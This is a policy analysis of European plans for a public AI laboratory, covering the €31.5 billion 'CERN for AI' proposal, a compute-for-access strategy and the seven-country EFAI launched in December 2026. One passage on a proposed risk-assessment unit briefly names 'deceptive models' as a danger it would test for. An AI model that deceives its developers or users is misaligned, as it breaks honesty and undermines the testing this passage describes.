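The two camps disagree less than their slogans imply. CLAIRE always wanted a network as well as a hub, and under its plan scientists would visit the hub temporarily and keep their university posts. This would address much of the worry about draining talent, although some visitors would surely stay longer than planned, and people with families might not come at all.

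The Centre for Future Generations has proposed adding a hub to RAISE. The hub's own research teams would work together on reliable general-purpose models, while programme directors would fund teams across Europe to pursue a specific goal for a fixed time, as the American defence research agency DARPA does. The Centre would take RAISE out of the Commission and perhaps make it a joint undertaking, so that it could pay competitive salaries. The teams could begin with rented computers and the existing AI factories, then become the main users of the public share of the gigafactories.

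A joint undertaking would be easier to set up than a treaty organisation, but it would still need money that RAISE doesn't have, and someone would have to choose a host city. The negotiations over the 2028 budget are the obvious time to try to create one. If the research grants start on schedule, the Commission will also know by then whether the materials science laboratories have begun to share their data and plan their work together, or have mostly used the money to continue their existing work.

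Hoos and Irgens call on a coalition of member states and like-minded countries to found the centre themselves rather than leave it to the Commission. Britain and Switzerland could then join as full members, as they have at CERN, and no reluctant government could block the centre. Seven countries formed a coalition for an AI laboratory in December 2026, but with the Commission and private partners, so the laboratory will not be the purely public organisation Hoos and Irgens want.

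## The €35 billion "CERN for AI" plan and the alternative of securing access

The most detailed plan for a central European AI laboratory comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. It argued for the laboratory in *CERN for AI* in 2024 and set out a design in *Building CERN for AI* in January 2025. The laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years. In September 2026, *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, from an expert group, concluded that catching up with the leading developers would cost far more and recommended that Europe instead bargain for guaranteed access to foreign models.

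### Research on AI that people can trust

The laboratory would aim to invent trustworthy general-purpose AI, meaning systems reliable and secure enough for a hospital or a power grid to depend on. The Centre regards this as an unsolved scientific problem. It argues that today's developers mostly copy one another's methods, so if those methods can't produce safe systems, they will all fail.

The laboratory would run between 3 and 10 research programmes at once, and its leaders would divide the computing time among them. The Centre gives four examples of what they could study:

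- Neurosymbolic AI combines the pattern recognition of today's models with formal logic, as in Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2, which solves olympiad geometry problems.
- Safety by design aims for a mathematical proof that a system can't leave the limits its designers set. The British research agency ARIA has put £59 million into this.
- "Bounded" systems imitate human reasoning, which should make their behaviour easier to predict.
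- Mechanistic interpretability looks inside a model for the patterns that produce its behaviour. Anthropic used it to make a version of Claude that steered every conversation towards the Golden Gate Bridge.

As the last example shows, companies do some of this research. But the Centre argues that they put most of their resources into one approach, and that Europe shouldn't try to beat them at it. The laboratory would still train large models, partly to use as components and partly to earn money and gain experience. The 2025 blueprint adds work on hardware and on applications for problems such as climate change.

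### One hub, several computer sites

The Centre would organise the research in two tracks. In the first, it would fund teams at universities and companies through programme directors, as DARPA does. In the second, the laboratory's own staff would do sensitive work and turn promising results into large systems.

Staff would share a hub in a well-connected city, and the one to five computer campuses would go where there was plenty of land and a steady electricity supply. The Centre rejects putting a computer site in every member state, because chips in a large training run constantly exchange data and long distances slow them down.

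Two boards of independent experts would give public feedback, one on whether the research still served the mission and the other on plans to scale up and release models. A board of representatives from the member countries would have the final say, even if the experts thought a model too dangerous to release.

The founding members would be EU and European Economic Area states, plus trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Countries that joined later would get easy access to the open research, but to see sensitive work they would have to meet strict cybersecurity standards and perhaps conditions on the rule of law. The Centre recommends a joint undertaking as the legal form. The EU, the member countries and private partners would fund it, and later it would also earn money from licences and renting out computing power.

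Most of the research would be open, with basic security. For dangerous models and defence-related work, the Centre wants level 3 or 4 on a five-level scale from the American think tank RAND. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, level 4 should stop most routine operations by the most capable hacking organisations, and level 5 should stop even their top-priority operations. The Centre expects attacks that would take level 4 to stop, yet at first it asks for only level 3 around the models. If the laboratory built a frontier model, even level 4 might be too low, since a foreign intelligence service could make stealing it a priority.

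### How the Centre reached its estimate

The range of €30–35 billion comes from a calculation that adds up to €31.5 billion:

| Item | Main assumption | Cost over three years |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" at €65,000 each | €13 billion |
| Connections between chips | 28% and 15% on top of the chip price | €5 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts | €6.5 billion |
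| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year each | €4.5 billion |
| Electricity | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | Maintenance and administration | €1 billion |

The calculation is mostly correct. The stated assumptions give about €5.6 billion for connections and €0.9 billion for electricity, which differ from the amounts in the estimate, but the two differences cancel out. Almost 80% of the money would go on chips and the buildings and equipment around them, so the estimate depends mainly on how many chips a competitive laboratory needs.

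### What €31.5 billion would buy in 2026

The Centre chose 200,000 superchips to match what it expected the leading companies to have by 2026. Each superchip contains two AI chips, so the laboratory would have 400,000 chips under one management. This is a lot by European standards, since the seven planned gigafactories would have at least 600,000 between them.

The laboratory would spend about €10.5 billion a year, which is much less impressive beside the leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, up from $4 billion two years earlier, according to *Evropa a špičková AI* (Nič, 2026). Revenue is not the same as spending, but it gives an idea of what the two companies can afford without raising money from investors.

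Costs have also risen. *Frontier AI Initiative*, a later proposal from the Centre for Future Generations, estimates that frontier development costs grow 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a place at the frontier that cost €31.5 billion in 2024 would cost about €390 billion in 2026. Nič reports that contributors to the September strategy put a serious attempt to catch up at roughly €800 billion over the first three years. That is about 25 times the €31.5 billion figure and about as much as the joint borrowing that EU leaders agreed on during the pandemic.

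These figures are rough, and the €800 billion may include spending that the Centre did not count. But the gap is so large that €31.5 billion would almost certainly not be enough to get close to the frontier today. It would still fund a very large public laboratory that could test unusual ideas on a scale no European university can afford.

The two sides agree that too small an investment would be wasted. The Centre warned in 2024 that an underfunded project would produce an inferior model that hardly anyone used, and the strategy's contributors call a half-hearted attempt probably the worst course. They disagree about how much is enough. If the 2026 estimate is right, the Centre's original budget would now fund only a half-hearted attempt.

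The Centre for Future Generations still recommends a CERN for AI, but its *AI preparedness* lists the project under long-term positioning. The paper's more urgent measures include a unified European capital market and hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay.

### Owning a model or buying one

The case for the laboratory depends on four claims: that Europe needs frontier AI of its own, that companies will not supply it, that only pooled public money can pay for it, and that a public laboratory would spend that money well.

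The Centre compares losing access to frontier AI in this century with losing access to electricity in the last one. Experts consider weaker models an imperfect substitute, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*. Nič reports that the market pays a hundred times more for access to American frontier models than for a European "fast follower".

However, Europe could use frontier models without owning one. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* argues that sovereignty is about "leverage and choice", and that building a domestic version of every technology is unaffordable. The Commission seems to be moving in this direction. According to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität*, it now favours industrial applications over developing its own top models.

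The Centre for Future Generations answers that Europe can't lose access to technology it develops itself. The American export order of June 2026 made this argument much stronger. A European laboratory would still need American chips, but the chips it already owned would keep working if deliveries stopped. An American company can switch off a model on its own servers within hours. Owning both the chips and a model would protect Europe for some years, provided the model was good enough to replace the American one.

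### Mistral and the private sector

Mistral, a French developer, is the obvious counterexample to the claim that companies will not build advanced models in Europe. But the Centre pointed out in 2024 that Mistral's money came mostly from American investors, and that the best European model ranked only 11th on a popular leaderboard. Europe has not caught up since. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, notes that no frontier laboratory has its headquarters in the EU. According to Nič, European developers together earn less than 2% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, which is less than $2 billion a year.

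One could conclude that Mistral needs more customers and computing power, not a public competitor. A state laboratory would recruit from the same small group of engineers and might give away what Mistral is trying to sell. The EU already offers companies some help through a competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. According to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, the one winning project gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year to train a large general-purpose model. The prize is modest, so a disappointing result would not show that European companies cannot build frontier models.

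The claim is more convincing for the safety research that the Centre puts first. A company that finds a way to make AI reliable can't easily charge its competitors for the insight, especially if it publishes the method, so it has less reason than society does to spend years on the problem. This is a good argument for publicly funding the research, but the public body that spends the money does not need to compete with Mistral by selling models.

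### Who could pay

The Centre considers the investment too large for any single European government or company. It says funding the whole sum from the existing EU budget is unrealistic, and suggests joint borrowing or a pool of EU, national and private money.

Even pooled public money might not cover the higher estimate of €800 billion over three years, which is about €267 billion a year and more than the EU's annual budget. The EU has borrowed on that scale once, in response to the pandemic, and has so far firmly committed only about €1 billion to the gigafactories. Private partners could pay for part of the laboratory, but they would expect products in return. The Centre acknowledges that some partners might put speed ahead of trustworthiness, and wants the laboratory's leaders to set rules against this.

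Under the plan, the laboratory could rent its chips to companies and universities if the research failed. This would limit the financial loss as long as computing power was scarce, though the chips would lose value with each new generation.

In its January 2025 blueprint, the Centre for Future Generations also argues that the richest developer will not necessarily win, citing DeepSeek, which had comparatively few resources. If good ideas can make up for a smaller budget, €31.5 billion might achieve more than the comparison with OpenAI suggests. But good ideas could also make up for Mistral's smaller budget, so the same argument weakens the claim that only the public can pay.

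### Could a public laboratory spend the money well?

The plan depends on buying chips before they go out of date, and European public procurement is slow. The first gigafactories may not open until more than three years after the Commission launched its plan for them. If costs multiplied by 3.5 each year, they would rise more than fortyfold in three years. A laboratory could start sooner by renting computers, but the Centre warns that renting from foreign cloud companies would bring back the dependence the laboratory is meant to end.

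Governments that contribute also tend to want some of the money spent at home. The European Space Agency has a rule of placing contracts in each member state roughly in proportion to what that state pays. In AI, 16 EU countries train models in their own languages through a programme called ALT-EDIC. The Centre criticises the programme, saying that less than €100 million divided among 16 participants can't produce a competitive model.

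The Centre would offer governments a share of the laboratory's income and remote access to its models, rather than a site each. Up to five governments could also host a computer campus. That might satisfy the largest contributors, but a finance minister in a small country could reasonably prefer a local site that provides jobs to a share of the income from models that don't exist yet.

The Centre's choice of legal form, a joint undertaking, would make it harder to pay researchers enough. The Centre's budget assumes an average of €500,000 per employee per year, which may be necessary because leading companies have offered top researchers millions of dollars in shares. But existing joint undertakings such as EuroHPC employ people under EU staff rules. To pay the salaries in its budget, the laboratory would need an exemption or would have to employ its researchers through a partner organisation.

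The Centre's plan includes sensible answers to most of these problems, including a single hub and leaders who have built data centres. But they all require governments to give up control over sites, contracts and salaries before the laboratory has achieved anything. This makes the fourth claim the hardest of the four to accept.

### Should the laboratory also judge safety?

The Centre wants the laboratory to have a unit for risk assessment, information sharing and disclosure (RAID). Its staff would test frontier models, collect reports of AI incidents from outside companies and warn governments about what they found. They would handle dangers specific to AI, such as deceptive models, and pass cybersecurity incidents to ENISA. RAID would be independent of regulators so that companies could report incidents without fear of a fine.

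Building and testing AI models require many of the same resources, including rare technical skills, large computers and secure rooms. People who have trained a large model know where to look for faults. They could also examine the laboratory's own models throughout development, whereas outside testers often see only the finished product.

But independence from regulators would not reassure a company that saw the laboratory as a competitor. Anthropic would share details of its unreleased models with an organisation building rival ones. RAID's staff would also have to tell their own director if the laboratory's most expensive model was too dangerous to release. The United States had a similar problem with its Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate bodies.

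Like every developer, the laboratory would need internal testers, but European governments should not rely on them to judge other developers' models.

Taking RAID out of the laboratory would still leave a conflict of interest. In a joint undertaking, the Commission would help govern the laboratory, and through the AI Office it would also supervise any general-purpose model the laboratory put on the EU market. An American developer facing a fine could ask whether the Office had been as strict with the EU's own model. The best way to answer would be to publish reports from an outside evaluator.

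### Compute in exchange for access

The September strategy starts from the possibility, which its contributors acknowledge is open to dispute, that AI will transform the economy, science and geopolitics within a few years. If this happens, they argue, Europe will need dependable access to the best models, which it currently lacks. They consider both building such models and buying access to them, but focus on buying because of the "extremely high costs" of a successful European project.

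Their main proposal is to trade "compute for access", which Nič describes in detail. American and Chinese developers urgently need sites where they can build data centres and connect them to the grid. France, Scandinavia, Spain and Portugal have cheap electricity, while Germany and Poland have old industrial sites with large power connections. A European government would offer a developer a site and a fast permit. In return, the developer would sign a contract guaranteeing access to its models on the same terms that customers in its home country get. The guarantee would cover restricted programmes such as Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic first released Mythos. A developer that broke the contract could lose its favourable electricity supply and, in an extreme case, its chips.

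The group wants Europe to have 15% of the world's AI data centre capacity by 2030, up from about 5% now. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one* that the world total will keep growing, so tripling today's capacity would not be enough. If the world total doubled by 2030, Europe's capacity would have to grow sixfold.

Schnitzer, the group's convenor, says Europe needs another 45 gigawatts of power for data centres by 2030 and about €1.3 trillion of investment (medianet's *Experten legen Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb vor* (2026)). That is almost 100 times the power the Centre planned for its laboratory, and more than the €800 billion that a European frontier project would cost. But Schnitzer expects much of the money to come from abroad, and investors in data centres can recover their money by selling computing power. Taxpayers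 would carry much more of the risk of a public laboratory.

### When a foreign government cuts off access

The main weakness of the access strategy is that a contract binds the developer but not the developer's government. When the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models in June, Anthropic had to comply. A contract with a European country would not have changed that, although it might have entitled the country to compensation.

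A data centre on European soil would give the developer a strong reason to lobby its own government against a cut-off. Europe still wouldn't have the model, because a government that took over the chips would lack the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. It could use the chips for other models, but the experts' verdict on weaker substitutes would then apply. The contract could require the developer to keep a copy of the weights in Europe, but an American government willing to cut Europe off would be unlikely to let that copy leave the country.

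The strategy's contributors also want a group of willing member states to use Europe's strong positions in the AI supply chain. The best known is held by ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, however, finds that Europe has "only limited leverage in the AI value chain".

Threatening to ban exports of ASML's machines might deter a long cut-off of access to AI models, but it would do little about one that lasted 18 days, as the June order did. Chip factories already have many of the machines, so a ban would reduce the supply of new chips only gradually, while access to a model can end in a day. A ban would also hurt ASML, and Washington could retaliate by withholding the American parts in the machines.

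RAND Europe itself proposes a report on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Someone with great political authority and technical credibility would lead the report and outline a common European strategy. The report could at least establish which threats Europe could carry out without doing itself too much harm. The experts in the AI Office's findings also want a clear assessment of Europe's leverage.

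The Commission is preparing more modest measures. Besides its contingency plan for a cut-off, it will look into buying access jointly, according to The Record. Joint purchasing would make Europe a more important customer and could secure better terms from developers, but it would not stop a foreign government from restricting access either.

### A reserve model and shared computers

Securing access is the better first step, because it gives European companies the best models now and leaves most of the investment to others. A European model would be most useful as a reserve. If foreign access stopped, hospitals and public authorities could switch to a model a year behind, which would be much better than none. The strategy's warning against half-hearted attempts applies less to a reserve, because a reserve would not have to win customers from OpenAI. Governments would still have to keep updating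 a model that few people used in normal times, and that spending is easy to cut. Some experts in the AI Office's findings favour a similar combination of secure access and selective investment in riskier research.

Both approaches could also use the same computers. If host governments reserved 1% of the additional 45 gigawatts for public research, a laboratory would have about 450 megawatts, nearly as much as the Centre proposes, without buying the chips. Governments would need to write this condition into the contracts before the data centres were built, while developers still needed their land and electricity.

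## The seven-country AI laboratory announced in December 2026

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris together with the European Commission. It will be a non-profit laboratory for open research on new kinds of AI. EFAI is the closest project to a CERN for AI that European governments have agreed on, but by the reported figures it would have only about a ninth as many chips as one large gigafactory.

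### What the founders have announced

The founders will combine public computing time with private investment, according to the French presidency's press release, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The amounts come from press reports. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives a total of more than €1 billion and says the laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

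The figure for computing time is the least certain. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) puts it at 100 million GPU hours a year, but AI agents wrote that article from a FrenchWeb report, and the site published it without human review.

The two sums differ by at least €200 million, which could be cash from governments or the value of the computing time. If it is the computing time, the 500 million GPU hours over five years would be valued at about €0.40 each, far less than companies charge to rent advanced chips. The €1 billion therefore probably excludes most of the public contribution, unless the real total is much higher.

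The laboratory's funding, leadership and location are less clear. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) names one member of the advisory committee, Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS. Eight large companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mistral and Siemens, also made AI pledges at the Paris summit, but Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* links those pledges to separate projects, such as chip design centres and low-emission aircraft. The pledges do not show that any of the eight is funding EFAI.

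### From the Frontier AI Initiative to EFAI

The Commission announced a Frontier AI Initiative in October 2025 as part of its Apply AI Strategy, a plan to get more European organisations using AI. France, Germany and the Commission then planned to launch the world's best-funded non-profit AI initiative in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Centre for Future Generations.

By February 2026 the planners' list of possible research subjects included reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and AI for robots and other machines. The laboratory was meant to do research at too early a stage for companies to sell, and then let its researchers start their own companies. Funding, location and leadership were undecided, according to *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

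EFAI is very probably this laboratory under a new name. France, Germany and the Commission back both, the legal form is the same, and the reported research subjects overlap. If they are the same laboratory, it launched at least eight months late. The cost of frontier development would have more than doubled during the delay at the growth rate the Centre estimates.

The AI Office also set up an expert forum of AI developers, investors, researchers and officials to inform the Frontier AI Initiative. The forum first met in April 2026. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises the views of more than 100 experts, who thought the next one or two years could be decisive.

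The experts thought Europe should first make itself a better place to invest, rather than start with a public laboratory, because private investment drives frontier AI. They considered computing power and the energy to run it the most urgent needs. They also wanted more money for growing companies, clearer copyright and data protection rules for training data, and better ways to attract and keep talent. Some suggested that Europe should also back a few high-risk projects, including alternatives to today's methods.

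EFAI acts on that last suggestion but does little about the others, because it will use public computers that governments have bought or would have bought anyway. The forum also discussed how Europe could secure access to foreign models, and the AI Office plans to work on all the recommendations. EFAI therefore seems to fulfil the laboratory part of the Frontier AI Initiative, while the AI Office continues with the rest.

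The Centre for Future Generations wanted the Initiative to do the research that is hardest to share, such as work with both civilian and military uses, because RAISE and its network of existing laboratories could support open research. That part of the idea may have been lost, because EFAI can't take on much of this sensitive work if it publishes everything. It could set up a closed section, but it would need the security measures that the Centre recommends against espionage.

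### About 11,400 chips and €160 million a year

A GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU hours a year equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. The table compares EFAI with a large gigafactory and with the Centre's €35 billion plan for a CERN for AI.

| | EFAI | Comparison | How many times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 11,400 | At least 100,000 in one large gigafactory | 9 |
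| Chips | 11,400 | 400,000 in the €35 billion plan | 35 |
| Money per year | €160 million | €11.7 billion in the €35 billion plan | 73 |

The last row overstates the difference because the €160 million excludes the public computing time, while the €11.7 billion includes chips and buildings. At an assumed price of €2 per GPU hour, EFAI's computing time would be worth €200 million a year. With that added, the larger plan would still have 32 times as much to spend.

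EFAI could still be a serious research laboratory. If it spent all the private money on staff, at the €500,000 per person that the larger plan assumes, it could employ 320 people. It could also train large models. If its chips were no better than Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022, and ran at 40% of their top speed, its yearly allowance of computing time would amount to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. That is 14 times the threshold at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. If EFAI trained a model above that threshold and released it, the AI Office would have to supervise the product of a laboratory that the Commission helped to found.

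EFAI will have to rely on existing machines until the gigafactories open, which is unlikely before the second half of 2028. EOC's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* includes a 2025 Commission text that describes a gigafactory of 100,000 chips as about four times the size of the AI factories Europe was then setting up. By that measure, EFAI would need nearly half of one AI factory. Unless governments add capacity, other researchers and startups will have less computing time in the laboratory's first year.

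### The bet on new architectures

An architecture is the basic design of an AI model, which determines how it processes information and what it can learn. Today's leading systems grew out of large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. EFAI will look for different architectures. Le Fil IA mentions one, the world model, which predicts how a physical scene will change, for example what will happen to a cup if a robot's arm pushes it.

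EFAI can't outspend American developers, so it needs an idea that makes their spending matter less. Germany's innovation agency SPRIND is taking a similar approach with its Next Frontier AI Challenge. SPRIND says that to qualify, teams had to propose at least a tenfold improvement on an important measure, such as the data or energy a system needs. If EFAI found a method that needed a tenth of the computing power, its 11,400 chips could do the work of 114,000.

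The industry may also have overlooked good ideas. Markus Wulfmeier, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told SPRIND that the field has concentrated its attention and computing power on a few approaches, and that the assumptions behind them are starting to look weak. The Centre for Future Generations adds that companies under pressure to release products have less reason to try unproven methods, whereas a non-profit can tolerate more failures.

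Science|Business reports that some Europeans think they have an advantage because their scientists are more sceptical of language models than the American companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for these models. This is an advantage only if the sceptics are right. The AI Office's experts observed that frontier models went from struggling with basic tasks to approaching the limits of current tests in about three years, so a new design would have to overtake a method that is still improving quickly.

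It would also have to work at a large scale. Many ideas that look promising in small experiments lose their advantage in bigger models, so EFAI would need ever larger training runs to find out which ones keep it. The Centre cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models from 2027. EFAI has about that much for five years. It could discover a better method and demonstrate it on a medium-sized model, but someone else would probably have to pay for the frontier version.

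The original plan for the Frontier AI Initiative allowed for this, since private investors were supposed to take over once a project was ready. Those investors might not be European. The Paris startup AMI Labs, which the AI pioneer Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, raised about $1 billion to develop world models. Its backers include Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment company, according to IO+, a Dutch technology news site. The Commission is working on a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund that could invest in European AI companies, which might keep more of EFAI's spin-outs European-owned.

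AMI Labs also weakens the argument that the private sector neglects such research. It raised roughly as much in one funding round as EFAI's private partners have promised over five years. There is still room for a second laboratory, especially one that publishes results a startup would keep to itself. But the two would compete for the same researchers, and AMI Labs can offer them shares.

Publishing would also help EFAI's competitors. If EFAI released a method that was ten times more efficient, OpenAI could apply it to far more chips than EFAI has, perhaps within months. European hospitals and manufacturers would benefit from cheaper AI, but Europe would not gain much independence. The researchers who invented the method would understand it best and could start companies before others caught up. EFAI could extend that head start by delaying publication, but it would then be less open than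 its founders promised.

For these reasons EFAI is a sensible bet for a laboratory of its size, but it would do little to reduce Europe's immediate dependence on foreign models. At the Paris summit Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where the risks of dependency were greatest. But a hospital that lost access to an American language model could not replace it with a model for controlling robots.

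The timing doesn't fit either. Two days before the launch, the EU's special envoy for AI industrial strategy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). If EFAI opens on schedule, it will have been running for 5 to 14 months when that period ends, and few new architectures go from an idea to a useful product that quickly.

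The announcement is only a few days old, and the clearest reactions so far come from its political sponsors. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, said at the summit that Europe could win the AI race. EFAI partly answers an earlier appeal from outside government. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an October open letter from 59 leaders in science and business, listed flagship institutions for European talent among its five priorities. Another priority was a "reality check" on AI investment, and €160 million a year is unlikely to satisfy those leaders on that point.

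### Seven countries instead of 27

EFAI is a coalition of the willing, in which some EU countries have gone ahead without waiting for the others. It is small compared with other European AI programmes. Eighteen member states support the gigafactory programme (Loupia, 2026, *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d’euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin*), and nineteen are taking part in IPCEI-AI, a programme of more than €10 billion for industrial AI (Krempl, 2026, *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*). The research consortium that will run the pilot of RAISE has centres in 17 countries (Nauka w Polsce, 2026, *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie*).

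The seven founding countries include the EU's three largest economies and are home to about 60% of its population. Spain is the largest EU country not among them. Britain, Switzerland and Canada, which the Centre for Future Generations wanted as partners, are not founders either.

Seven countries can choose a site and a director more easily than 27, and they face less pressure to give every member a share of the work. EFAI should open four to seven months after its launch, whereas CERN took almost five years to set up. But this comparison understates EFAI's setup time, because the Commission announced the Frontier AI Initiative in October 2025. Counting from then, the laboratory will have taken about a year and a half. That is still faster than any of the EU agencies considered earlier, though much slower than France, Germany and the Commission had hoped.

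The other 20 member states have no direct say in what EFAI studies. This would be hard to justify if the laboratory used EuroHPC's supercomputers, since the EU budget helps pay for them. A researcher in Lisbon could wait longer for computing time because a laboratory her government doesn't belong to was using it. The founders could reduce the problem by letting researchers from every member state apply to work there and by publishing the terms on which new countries can join. The rules for programmes like IPCEI-AI already require that all member states get a genuine chance to take part.

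Accountability is harder to arrange. The European Parliament can question the Commission about its role, and the EU's auditors can track any EU money, but a non-profit answers mainly to its board. The founders will have to decide how many board seats go to governments, scientists and investors. The Centre recommends having both technical and political members, who can make some decisions without consensus. This would let EFAI act faster, but it could leave a smaller country such as Luxembourg with little influence over a laboratory it helped create.

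The private partners will want something in return for their €800 million, and a non-profit can't pay them dividends. They might ask for early access to results or the first chance to invest in new companies. Either could be reasonable, but a company that sees the research six months before its competitors gets a large benefit from publicly funded computers. Publishing the agreements with these partners would let outsiders judge whether the public is getting a fair return.

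A coalition without a treaty like CERN's is also easier to leave. France elects Macron's successor in April 2027, the same quarter the laboratory is supposed to open, and the next president may care less about it. The private commitments should last until about 2032, the middle of the EU's next long-term budget. According to the October letter, whatever Europe fails to secure in that budget "will not exist before 2035". If the founders want EU money to replace the private commitments, they will have to ask for it in the current negotiations, before EFAI has results to show.
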